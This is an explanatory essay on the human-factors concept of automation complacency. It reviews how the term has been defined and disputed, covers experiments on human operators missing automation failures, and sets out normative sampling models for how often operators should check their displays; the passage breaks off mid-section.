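# When is an operator complacent? The optimal-sampling and folk-model critiques of automation complacency

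## What automation complacency means and why the term is disputed

Automation complacency is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures. It refers to monitoring an automated system too little, so that the operator misses the system's failures or notices them late. Pilots, air traffic controllers, and chemical and nuclear plant operators spend part of their day monitoring systems that mostly run without intervention, and accident investigators have often attributed missed failures to complacency. Few people doubt that these operators miss failures, but there is disagreement about whether complacency explains the misses and how much monitoring counts as too little.

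In a hypothetical case, a control-room operator adjusts one process by hand, answers calls from the plant floor, and monitors a controller that keeps the temperature of a storage tank within limits. The controller has worked for weeks without a fault. One afternoon it stops working, the temperature climbs for four minutes, and she notices only when an alarm sounds. An investigator writes that she had become complacent.

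The investigator is right only if several things besides the delay are true. The rising temperature must have been visible on the operator's display before the alarm. She must have failed to look at it, rather than looked and misread it, and an extra look or two must have been likely to catch the fault in time. She must also have looked less often than she should have, which nobody can establish without some account of how often she should have looked, given the calls and the other process. If "complacent" keeps its everyday sense, she must also have neglected the display because she felt content, not because the phone rang. The four-minute delay alone is weak evidence for any of this.

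### Supervising, monitoring and missing

She and the tank controller are an example of supervisory control, in which a computer runs a process while a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reproduces a ten-level scale by David Kaber and Mica Endsley that divides any task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. At the lowest level, the person does all four. At the ninth level, supervisory control, the computer generates the options, selects one and implements it, and shares the monitoring with the person. At the tenth, full automation, the computer does all the monitoring too. Monitoring is therefore the last routine duty the person keeps, which may be part of why a missed failure looks so much like the supervisor's fault.

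Barnhart, Billings and colleagues (1975), in *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations*, describe the goal of monitoring as detecting and identifying undesired states of a system, and they list scanning and vigilance among the behaviours that serve it. Their description does not require the operator to watch continuously. An operator with other work to do monitors by sampling, which means looking at a source of information from time to time.

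A miss is a failure that the operator did not detect, or did not detect soon enough to matter. The word describes an outcome, and quite different behaviour can lead to it. Someone who looks at a gauge exactly every fifteen seconds will still miss about a third of the faults that show for only ten seconds, because those faults come and go between looks. Sometimes there is no warning to see. In May 1976 the radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The indication that should have told controllers the display was frozen failed too, and the screens went on showing an apparently normal picture (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Controllers could not have found that warning however often they checked.

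People also confuse a machine's reliability with its failure frequency. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation does its job correctly. Failure frequency is the number of failures in a given time, so it also depends on how often the automation has a job to do. A system that handles 600 events an hour and gets 99 per cent of them right fails six times an hour. A system that gets only 90 per cent right but handles one event every ten hours fails about once in a hundred hours, so its operator may work for two weeks without seeing a failure. What an operator learns to expect, and the odds that any given look will find something, depend on failure frequency. An investigator who knows only that the automation was "highly reliable" therefore doesn't know much about how often the operator had reason to look.

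### Definitions since 1976

The definition of complacency that later papers repeat comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976 to collect voluntary reports of threats to flight safety from pilots, controllers and others. As Gawron gives it, complacency is self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory ...". Later papers usually date the definition to 1976 and cite the system's first quarterly report, by Billings and colleagues, but the word "complacency" does not appear in that report. Billings and colleagues did write that growing automation had brought human factors problems whose potential for serious trouble people might not yet fully understand.

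The ASRS definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a belief (that the system is in order) and a behaviour (non-vigilance). An investigator can hope to observe only the behaviour. The belief is also hard to fault. If the tank controller fails once in a hundred hours and each fault lasts four minutes, an operator who assumes the system is fine is right for 5,996 minutes in every 6,000. The word "unjustified" in the definition therefore has to mean that she had not checked enough to be entitled to the assumption, given the possible consequences of being wrong, rather than that the assumption was false or improbable. The definition contains no measure of how much checking is enough.

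In a 1981 paper, Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, described complacency as a state marked by a "low index of suspicion" and asked in the title whether the term was useful for air safety. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, attributes to the same paper the claim that experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, although they ought to prevent accidents. If so, the term is awkward for investigators, because they can treat a pilot's experience as a safeguard before a crash and still cite it as a cause afterward.

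Wiener accepted that automation had changed the job. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry argued that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a function but whether they should. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener described highly reliable equipment that required less physical effort from crews but more planning and monitoring. He added that many pilots worried that complacency might affect their own performance. The 1981 question was narrower, asking whether the word "complacency" helps anyone understand the problem.

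More definitions have appeared since. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) applies the term to a pilot who "over-relies on and excessively trusts the automation" and then fails to supervise it. *Automation induced complacency potential*, a 2019 paper on a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, defines it as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". In a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones found that earlier writers had defined complacency in terms of boredom, overconfidence, contentment, workload, trust and attention, and concluded that there was little scientific agreement on what it is or how it develops. She would drop the label and ask how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate.

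The word is also used outside automation. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75 per cent of them. In one near miss from that work, a team near Doncaster walked back along a line with trains still running because the same walk had gone well earlier in the day. The team was not supervising any automated system. Aerossurance cautions that the 75 per cent figure depends on how consistent the coders were, and that some of them may have found the word a convenient label. *Intervention Strategies*, a report on managing human error in aviation, lists complacency and fatigue among "less defined, often vague sources of error", in contrast to landings on the wrong runway. The contrast is fair, since two analysts with the same radar track will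 agree on which runway an aircraft landed on.

Most of these definitions depend on a word such as "unjustified", "low", "over-relies" or "sub-optimal". Using these words means comparing a person's conduct with a standard, which the definitions do not supply.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, came closest to addressing this problem. They reviewed the empirical studies and arrived at a working definition with three parts: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard or optimal value, and performance observably suffers as a result. This definition no longer includes self-satisfaction, so researchers can apply it without inferring the operator's state of mind.

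The choice between the ASRS and 2010 definitions changes who counts as complacent. Gawron reports that Debra Jones and Mica Endsley analyzed 143 incidents from the ASRS files for 1986 to 1992 and found that failure to monitor was the major problem, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category with fewer cases. One of Gawron's examples of distraction is the Eastern Air Lines jet that flew into the ground near Miami in December 1972 while its crew worked on a landing-gear light. A crew like that is hardly complacent under the ASRS definition, since busy people need not be self-satisfied, but it may well be under the 2010 definition if its monitoring fell below the standard.

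Because the definition requires visible harm, two operators who look at their displays in exactly the same pattern can be classified differently. If the automation fails on only one operator's shift, only that operator meets the definition.

The middle part of the definition matters most for the dispute. By requiring that monitoring fall below "some standard or optimal value", Parasuraman and Manzey concede that a charge of complacency needs a benchmark, meaning the checking behaviour that a stated model of good monitoring prescribes for the task. Without one, a researcher can show that one group looked less often than another, or missed more failures, but not whether the first group looked too little or the second too much. A "standard" might be an airline's written procedure or a comparison group's performance, whereas an "optimal value" has to be calculated, so a pilot could meet one and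 fall short of the other.

Complacency in this sense differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice instead of using one's own judgement and information. Automation bias leads people to miss what the aid did not flag or to act on its advice when it is wrong.

### Three positions on the term

Researchers who defend the term treat complacency as a measured effect: people who monitor automation while doing other work miss failures they would otherwise catch. The effect can be produced in the laboratory, as a much-cited 1993 experiment did by varying how consistently the automation performed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. These researchers would find the control-room operator's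 case familiar, and would explain it by her workload and the controller's long run without a fault, without assuming that she was lazy.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who both studied how people supervise machines, accept that operators miss failures but object to inferring complacency from a miss. In their view, the term is warranted only if the operator checked less often than a model of ideal checking requires. An operator who checks exactly as often as the model requires (Moray's word is "eutactic") can still miss things, and calling her complacent blames her for limits that any strategy would have when one person has several tasks. Aerossurance quotes them as saying that supposedly complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". On their account, an investigator's claim of complacency could be true, but the investigator has not calculated how often the operator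 should have checked.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two researchers on accidents and safety, argue that "complacency" is a folk model, an everyday explanation that relabels behaviour without explaining it. *Complacency*, an article on the aviation reference site SKYbrary, notes that use of the term is "sometimes disputed" and gives the core objection, which is that a folk model replaces one big term with another when it should break the big term down into smaller ones. The resulting explanation is circular, because the operator missed the failure because she was complacent, and the evidence that she was complacent is that she missed the failure. Barnhart and colleagues described a similar problem in 1975, before the ASRS received its first report. They wrote that safety workers had long recognised that blaming an accident on "pilot error" does not explain why the pilot made the error.

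## The case that complacency is a measurable effect

Raja Parasuraman, then a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, treated complacency as measurable. He and his colleagues compared the share of faults people caught when they monitored a system unaided with the share they caught when software monitored it and they had to catch the faults it missed. If people did worse in the second case, the researchers called the shortfall complacency. For example, a trainee who catches 18 of 20 faults unaided, but only 9 of 20 that the software misses, has a shortfall of 45 percentage points.

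The researchers attributed the shortfall to competition for attention, since manual tasks take time from the automated one. If they are right, the shortfall should appear when the operator has other work to do and shrink when she has none. An experiment could disprove that prediction, which matters to those who defend the term "complacency" against Dekker and Hollnagel.

### The task battery

Much of the evidence comes from experiments using the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, software published by NASA's Langley Research Center in 1990 that gives non-pilots a rough equivalent of a pilot's workload. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, ran three of its tasks at once in separate windows. The tracking task is to hold a drifting circle in the centre of its window with a joystick. The fuel task is to keep two main tanks at a set level by pumping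 from supply tanks, using pumps that have varying flow rates and occasionally stop for a minute. The monitoring task shows four temperature and pressure gauges whose pointers move constantly, normally around the middle of the scale. A malfunction shifts the point around which one of the pointers moves.

Software can take over any of these tasks, and in the complacency experiments it took over the gauges. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed lit and only the pointer showed the fault. The participant then had ten seconds to press the right key before the gauge reset itself and the fault counted as a miss.

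Researchers still use the battery. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), 72 undergraduates worked on OpenMATB, an open-source version that adds a fourth task, communications, and keeps the ten-second limit on correcting a gauge.

### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman's group expected people to stop watching automation that always behaved the same way. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who described how people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and how each later encounter in the same circumstances strengthens that view. Among the conditions that produce this effect, Langer listed routine, repetition, and very high or very low workload, all of which can occur in a cockpit.

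To test this, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 adults do the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. For one group the software's reliability was constant: it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) in every block for half of the group, and 9 of the 16 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. For the second group it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The 9 out of 16 figure comes from the team's own report, though some later summaries give the lower level as 52 per cent. Each person worked for two hours over four sessions, and for the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the gauge automation off to imitate a total failure.

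In the first block the two groups did not differ reliably, but in every later block the variable-reliability group caught more of the malfunctions that the software had missed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported in the journal paper that followed, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, that the variable-reliability group detected 82 per cent of automation failures and the constant-reliability group 33 per cent. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When the automation was turned off, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

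This is a large difference, and the researchers could rule out several ordinary explanations for it. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates when they did everything by hand. They had the same instructions and responded equally fast, so neither was trading accuracy for speed. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the better monitors were not neglecting those tasks.

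That last result suggests that the constant-reliability group could have watched the gauges more closely without doing visibly worse on the other tasks. This is about as close as the experiment comes to showing that they watched too little. But if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the other tasks, as the attention account suggests, one might expect them to have better tracking or fuel scores than the other group, and they did not. Perhaps they were already doing those tasks as well as they could, so extra attention brought no gain, or perhaps some of that attention was not put to good use.

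The researchers were also surprised that the software's reliability made no difference within the constant-reliability group. People with seven failures to catch in ten minutes did no better than people with two. If the number of failures determined how closely people watched, those with seven should have watched more closely. However, the 24 people were split into four subgroups of about six, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. In another experiment from 1993, May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, although even then they did worse than people working by hand.

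The instructions complicate the comparison with manual control. During practice, the researchers asked participants to give equal attention to all three tasks. Before the main sessions, they told them to focus on tracking and fuel because the software would now handle the gauges, but still to supervise the automation and correct whatever it missed. Some of the drop from manual performance may therefore come from participants following instructions. The instructions cannot explain why one group did so much worse than the other, because both groups received the same ones.

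### When nothing competes for attention

The 1993 paper included a second experiment, which brought the total to 40 people. Participants in it had only the gauges to watch. They caught about 97 per cent of the automation's failures, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or variable. This is the best single piece of evidence for the attention account, because the software and the faults were the same kind as before and the effect disappeared when the competing work was removed.

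In a separate study in the 1992 report, people monitored the gauges by hand while software did either the tracking or the fuel management. They responded to malfunctions faster than when they did all three tasks themselves, and somewhat more accurately, although the gain faded with practice. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable. They detected fewer automation failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, perhaps because a false alarm gives people something to check.

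The attention account also helps explain why an earlier study failed to find complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen always showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths. Participants had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant comparing altitudes repeatedly. Half of them had a computer aid that announced such pairs, and the other half had no aid. The researchers warned the aided group that the aid would miss a few pairs. It missed 2 of the 24, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

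Thackray and Touchstone found that the aided students detected 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students detected 36. They had expected the aided students to rely on the aid more and more, and to miss what it missed. The aided students were slower the first time the aid failed, taking 28 seconds on average against 14. Growing dependence would have increased this difference, but by the end of the session it had shrunk to two seconds and was no longer statistically significant.

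Thackray and Touchstone attributed the result to the students' motivation. They had told the aided students that an important part of their job was to back up the computer, and in their experience students took these simulations seriously, often behaving as if they were controlling real aircraft. The two groups gave similar ratings of their effort and attentiveness. Thackray and Touchstone also warned that two hours is short compared with a career spent working with a system that almost never fails.

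Parasuraman's second experiment suggests a further reason. People with nothing else to do catch nearly everything, and the students only had to watch the radar screen. They also had more time, since a conflict stayed on their screen for 90 seconds, while a gauge malfunction in the task battery lasted ten. The aided students took an average of 28 seconds to detect the first failure, which was fast enough for the radar task. Under a ten-second limit, many of those detections would have been misses, and the same behaviour could have looked like complacency.

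### Rare failures

Automation that fails twice in ten minutes is a poor model of the automation in an airliner. Parasuraman's group acknowledged this and suggested that complacency could also be a problem when automation is between 99 and 100 per cent reliable. Molloy and Parasuraman later tested the extreme case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once. Only about half of the participants caught the failure when they also had the other tasks to do.

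A single failure is closer to what a pilot faces, but it measures any one person coarsely. Someone who misses the only failure she gets scores zero, even if she looked at the gauges a moment before it began. A detection rate of about half therefore describes the group but doesn't show which participants monitored badly.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, repeated the test with different displays. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several instruments for failures, and the researchers also recorded whether participants caught a single automation failure over three sessions. Detection was worse when the automation was more reliable and when the monitoring task was more demanding. It also declined as people gained experience with the system. This decline agrees with the conclusion in *Complacency and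 bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not remove complacency.

Bailey and Scerbo also asked people how much they trusted the automation. Trust rose with reliability, and detection fell as trust rose. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which seems to be the basis for this paper, reports that people who had more trust and confidence in automation, and used it more often, by their own account, were poorer monitors overall. Trust may explain the poorer monitoring, since people who trust a system have less reason to check it. But the correlation does not show that trust caused it, because higher reliability both raised trust and reduced the number of failures.

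More recent work makes the role of trust less certain. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic with automation that missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Every three minutes the simulation paused for questions about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they went on to resolve more of the conflicts it had missed, whereas an earlier study by the same group had found that a rise in trust made people slower to respond. The 2025 results on workload and fatigue were closer to what Parasuraman would have predicted, because students resolved fewer missed conflicts when either was higher than usual for them.

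### Professionals and recent simulations

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers, but Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped while it was reliable, but when it missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

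Expertise may still help. In *The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026), flight experts and novices worked on the task battery with automated gauges. The experts did better on the automated task at every level of reliability, without doing worse at tracking or fuel management. At high reliability they may have kept this up by working harder. Both groups could still show a complacency effect, since an expert can catch more failures than a novice but fewer than she would by hand.

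Other recent experiments have tested which kind of automation makes failures hardest to catch. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people cope worse when the automation fails. The results Griffiths and colleagues obtained partly agreed. Students whose automation only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict resolved a missed conflict faster than students whose automation normally resolved conflicts by itself.

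In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) compared 192 people who had highlighting, automatic resolution or both, in an experiment where the automation failed only once. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher when highlighting alone failed than when automatic resolution alone failed. When only the automatic resolution failed, people who had both aids detected the failure about 24 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone. Bowden and colleagues concluded that participants had relied too heavily on the highlighting to direct their attention. Because everyone had some automation, the experiment did not measure the shortfall from manual control by which Parasuraman defined complacency.

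New evidence also suggests that an aid's good record makes people slower to notice its decline. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a 2026 study of aids whose accuracy drops without warning, found that people who began with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time needed a larger drop before they reported a failure. The gap was still there after 100 trials. This could be complacency, but it could also be a sensible response to a long run of correct advice.

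*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of a literature that Vasta and Biondi describe as mixed. Its outcomes are mental workload, where drivers look and how much they do things other than driving. These bear on attention but are not rates of missed failures, so the meta-analysis does not test the effect that Parasuraman's group reported.

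### Inferring monitoring from misses

In most of the experiments on missed failures, researchers recorded whether people pressed the right key in time and treated a low score as evidence of poor monitoring. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who tested 120 non-pilots, go further and define automation-induced complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction". Under that definition, a miss counts as complacency however often the person checked the automation.

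The inference from the 1993 figures leaves out how often participants looked at the gauges. If they looked at regular intervals and one look was always enough to spot a fault, someone who looked every 12 seconds would catch 83 per cent of the ten-second faults, and someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch 33 per cent. Those rates almost exactly match the two groups' scores, so the constant-reliability group may simply have looked less than half as often.

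But one look may not have been enough to recognise a fault. The pointers were always moving, so a person who glanced at a shifted pointer could have taken it for ordinary fluctuation, especially while thinking about the fuel tanks. People who looked every 15 seconds and recognised half of the faults they saw would also have scored 33 per cent. Telling them to look more often would only partly help, because their problem would be recognising faults.

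Even if the researchers had known that the constant-reliability group looked every 30 seconds, they would still have needed a benchmark for how often the group should have looked. The instructions did not supply one, because participants were instructed to concentrate on two other tasks without being told how much tracking error a caught malfunction was worth. To find out how often people looked, researchers had to record eye movements, as Bagheri and Jamieson did when they re-examined the 1993 experiment and as Foroughi and colleagues did later.

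## How often an ideal operator should look

A normative model gives researchers a benchmark for monitoring. It calculates what an ideal operator would do, given a goal, the consequences of acting and of failing to act, and the limits of human eyes and attention. A descriptive model predicts what real people do. Pilots who look at an altimeter half as often as a normative model prescribes may be at fault, or the model may be based on the wrong goal or consequences. If a descriptive model's prediction were off by the same amount, the model would be wrong.

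Most normative models of monitoring go back to John Senders, who in the 1950s used a theorem from communications engineering to study how people divide their attention among instruments.

### The sampling theorem

A slow-moving pointer needs fewer looks than a fast one, and the sampling theorem gives the minimum rate. Any pointer movement is a sum of sine waves, which are smooth, regular swings, some slow and some fast. The frequency of the fastest swing, in cycles per second (hertz), is the signal's bandwidth, W. Claude Shannon pointed out that evenly spaced readings, taken at least 2W times a second, determine the whole signal, including what it did between readings. Engineers call 2W the Nyquist rate.

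Take a pointer that swings from side to side once every two seconds. Its bandwidth is 0.5 hertz, so its Nyquist rate is one look a second. Someone who looks every two seconds finds the pointer in the same place each time and may conclude that it is not moving. Someone who looks every one and a half seconds may find it in the middle, then at the far left, in the middle, at the far right, and in the middle again. A pointer that swung once every six seconds would give exactly the same readings, and she could not tell the two apart. Once she looks more than once a second, no slower swing fits her readings. (At exactly one look a second she might catch the pointer in the middle every time, so strictly the rate has to be a little above 2W if the signal contains a swing at the very top of its band. Senders used 2W.)

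The factor of two arises because an observer needs two numbers to describe a swing of known frequency, its width and where in its cycle it started. Over ten seconds, a signal with a bandwidth of 0.5 hertz consists of five such swings, which complete one, two, three, four and five cycles in that time. That makes ten unknown numbers, so she needs ten readings, or one a second, which is 2W.

If the observer can also see how fast the pointer is moving, each look gives her two numbers, a position and a speed, so by the same count she needs only W looks a second. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, explain this with the sine wave, for which one reading per cycle is enough if the reader also knows the slope of the curve at that point. The person who looked every two seconds and always found the pointer in the middle would now see that it was moving fast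 as it passed. But people can't see very slow movement as movement, so Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, expected observers to look at slow dials more often than any simple theory would predict.

### Senders's ideal observer

Senders imagined an observer who can attend to only one dial at a time and wants to reconstruct what every dial has done, to within a stated error. The sampling theorem requires her to look at each dial at least 2W times a second, where W is the bandwidth of that dial's signal in hertz. How long each look must last depends on how much information she has to take in. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) sets out the derivation.

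Let A be the typical size of the pointer's movements and E the typical reading error she can tolerate, both as root mean squares. Shannon's theory gives the rate at which the dial produces information:

H = W log₂(A²/E²) = 2W log₂(A/E) bits per second

One bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. Since she looks 2W times a second, each look has to deliver log₂(A/E) bits. Psychologists had found that people take longer to react when a stimulus carries more information, and that under some conditions the relationship is a straight line. Senders assumed the same of looking:

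duration of a look = K log₂(A/E) + C

Here K is the time per bit, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and settling them on the dial. Multiplying the duration by the number of looks gives the share of her time that the dial takes up:

share of time = 2W [K log₂(A/E) + C]

Senders added up the shares to get the load from a whole panel. For example, suppose a panel has four dials with the bandwidths he used in his first experiment. If the pointers' movements are eight times the tolerable error, which makes three bits per look, and K is 0.05 seconds and C is 0.15 seconds, each look lasts 0.3 seconds.

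| Bandwidth (hertz) | Looks per second | Seconds between looks | Share of the observer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 6.3 | 5% |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 10% |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.8 | 38% |
| All four | 2.40 | | 72% |

Senders wanted designers to do this calculation before building a panel. A second 0.64-hertz dial would bring the total here to 110 per cent, so no observer could keep up. Requiring readings twice as precise would add one bit to each look and raise the total for the original four dials to 84 per cent.

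The formulas also show that looking too often wastes time. An observer who looks faster than the Nyquist rate gets less from each look, because successive readings partly repeat each other, and the extra looks give her no information that she could not have worked out already. In Senders's model the total reading time stays the same, but each extra look adds the fixed time C. If the observer in the illustration doubled her rate, reading would still take 36 per cent of her time, but moving her eyes would take 72 per cent, and she would again run out of time.

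Even an observer who follows the rule perfectly will miss things. Senders and colleagues compared the dials to customers waiting for a single clerk. If two dials need a look at the same moment, one has to wait, and something may happen on it in the meantime. They proposed using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how often this would occur and how many events an observer would miss. In the illustration, the observer is busy 72 per cent of the time, so if something else needs a glance at a random moment, there is about a 72 per cent chance that the observer will be looking elsewhere.

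They also allowed for forgetting. On their account, an observer looks at a dial when her uncertainty about it passes a critical level. That uncertainty grows because the pointer may have moved and because her memory of the last reading fades, so she will look again even at a dial that never changes.

Most operators don't need to reconstruct a signal. They usually want to know whether a reading has gone outside its limits, a task that Senders and colleagues call check-reading. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that the people in Senders's first experiment had been check-reading too. The 2W rule still predicted how they divided their looks, because every dial had equally large movements and the same limits. With unequal limits it would have failed, because a slow pointer that hovers just under its limit can need more looks than a fast one that never comes near its limit. Baron and Kleinman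 (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, called the agreement between the theory and the experiment "somewhat fortuitous" for this reason.

### Looking again sooner after a bad reading

For check-reading, the time until the next look should depend on what the last one showed. Elkind, one of Senders's co-authors, worked out a rule for this. Suppose that a signal varies randomly around zero with standard deviation σ, that the last reading was Y, and that the limit is L. The correlation between the signal now and the signal some time later, ρ, starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The best forecast of the signal is therefore ρY, which drifts back towards the average, and the uncertainty around that forecast grows as σ√(1 − ρ²). The observer accepts some small probability that the signal is over the limit, and looks again when the probability reaches that value:

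ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

The number n depends on the probability she accepts. It is about 2.33 for 1 per cent.

For example, suppose the correlation falls exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds, and the limit is at two standard deviations. After an average reading, the observer can wait 6.7 seconds. If the reading was one standard deviation above average, she should look again after 1.3 seconds, and if it was one and a half above, after 0.3 seconds. If the reading was on the limit, she shouldn't look away at all.

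In the same report, another co-author, Grignetti, proposed looking when the signal is most likely to be over the limit, which happens when ρ = Y/L. For the same signal and a reading one standard deviation above average, that probability peaks at about 4 per cent after 6.9 seconds, whereas Elkind's rule has the observer look again after 1.3 seconds. Both rules are reasonable, but Elkind's holds the risk down to a chosen level, while Grignetti's maximises the chance of seeing the signal over the limit on each look. A person who looked again after four seconds would be undersampling by Elkind's rule and oversampling by Grignetti's, so anyone setting a benchmark has to say what the observer is trying to achieve.

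### Carbonell: look where neglect is riskiest

Neither rule distinguishes a minor deviation from a disastrous one. Jaime Carbonell, who worked with Senders, built a model of a pilot that does. In his model, the instruments form a queue for the pilot's attention, and every look at one of them postpones looks at the others. Each instrument has a cost C, which the pilot pays if its reading crosses a dangerous threshold, and a probability P that the reading is past that threshold now. The total risk of looking at nothing is the sum over all instruments of

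C × P/(1 − P)

Looking at an instrument removes its term from the sum, so a pilot who wants the lowest remaining risk should look at the instrument with the largest term.

Carbonell used C × P/(1 − P) rather than C × P so that the pilot would eventually look at every instrument. P/(1 − P) grows without limit as P approaches 1, so the pilot gets to even the instrument with the lowest cost. Suppose a minor instrument has a cost of 1 and a probability of 0.5, and an important one has a cost of 10 and a probability of 0.05. C × P is 0.5 for both. With Carbonell's formula the minor instrument scores 1.0 and the important one 0.53, so the pilot looks at the minor one.

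P rises as time passes without a look. Carbonell assumed that, if the pilot does nothing, the reading wanders like a random walk from wherever he last saw it, and does not return to zero by itself. If the pilot has corrected a deviation, the expected reading moves back towards the desired value. The variance around it grows as

σ²(1 − ρ² + Ht)

where t is the time since the last look, and H is a small constant that allows for the pilot's forgetting and for a steady drift of the aircraft. Because of H, the probability of trouble on a neglected instrument goes on rising towards certainty. The mathematics of such a queue was too hard to solve directly, so Carbonell simulated it on a computer.

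Senders and colleagues' 1969 study based its costs on pilots' own judgements. Three military pilots flew a simulator and then filled in questionnaires about how far each reading could safely stray and how much it mattered. One erased his costs for the landing approach and wrote in new ones. The researchers were at first sceptical about using these answers, but concluded that, with a few minor exceptions, they represented the pilots' strategies well.

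That is good evidence that the answers help to predict where pilots look, but relying on them is a weakness if the model is to serve as a benchmark. A pilot who underestimates the cost of neglecting the fuel gauge will look at it too seldom and still match the model perfectly, because the model includes his mistake. To judge whether he looked often enough, an investigator would need costs from another source.

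### Sheridan: is another look worth its price?

In Carbonell's model, the pilot is always looking at something and must choose what. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied supervisory control, asked in 1970 how long a supervisor should wait between looks. In his model, the supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information he has. As that information becomes outdated, the settings fit the process less well, until the benefit of looking again outweighs the burden. Sheridan calculates, before the supervisor looks, how much looking would improve his decisions on average.

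Let V(t) be the payoff per second that the supervisor can expect t seconds after a look, and c the cost of a look. If he looks every T seconds, his net payoff per second is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ V(t) dt − c/T

The integral averages the payoff over the interval. Short intervals keep this average high but make c/T large, and the best T balances the two. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment that used a measure of this kind, the time-averaged cost of sampling plus the mean squared gap between the process and the operator's setting.

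Suppose again that the signal has a ten-second time constant, and that the supervisor's loss each second is the square of the error. If the penalty for one look equals the loss from one second of not knowing where the signal is, he should look about every four seconds. The best interval lengthens as the penalty rises, and once the penalty reaches five seconds' worth of that loss, the best policy is to stop looking and leave the control at its average setting. Under Sheridan's approach, it can therefore be best not to look at a moving signal at all, which is never the case under the sampling theorem.

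Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, pointed out that the calculation leaves out an extra task. The operator has to work out the interval and judge when it has run out, and this task has its own deadline. He also described the sampling theorem as the best guide only when the operator has no other information. When there are costs and payoffs to consider, the operator should look more often at the more important variables.

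### Checking for rare failures

Any benchmark based on the displayed signal has a problem when automation is working, because the automation keeps the signal steady and its bandwidth doesn't reflect how fast it can change after a failure. Suppose the storage tank's temperature drifts up and down once an hour while the controller works. Its bandwidth is one cycle in 3,600 seconds, so by the 2W rule the operator needs to look once every half hour. But if the controller fails, the temperature can climb to the alarm level in four minutes.

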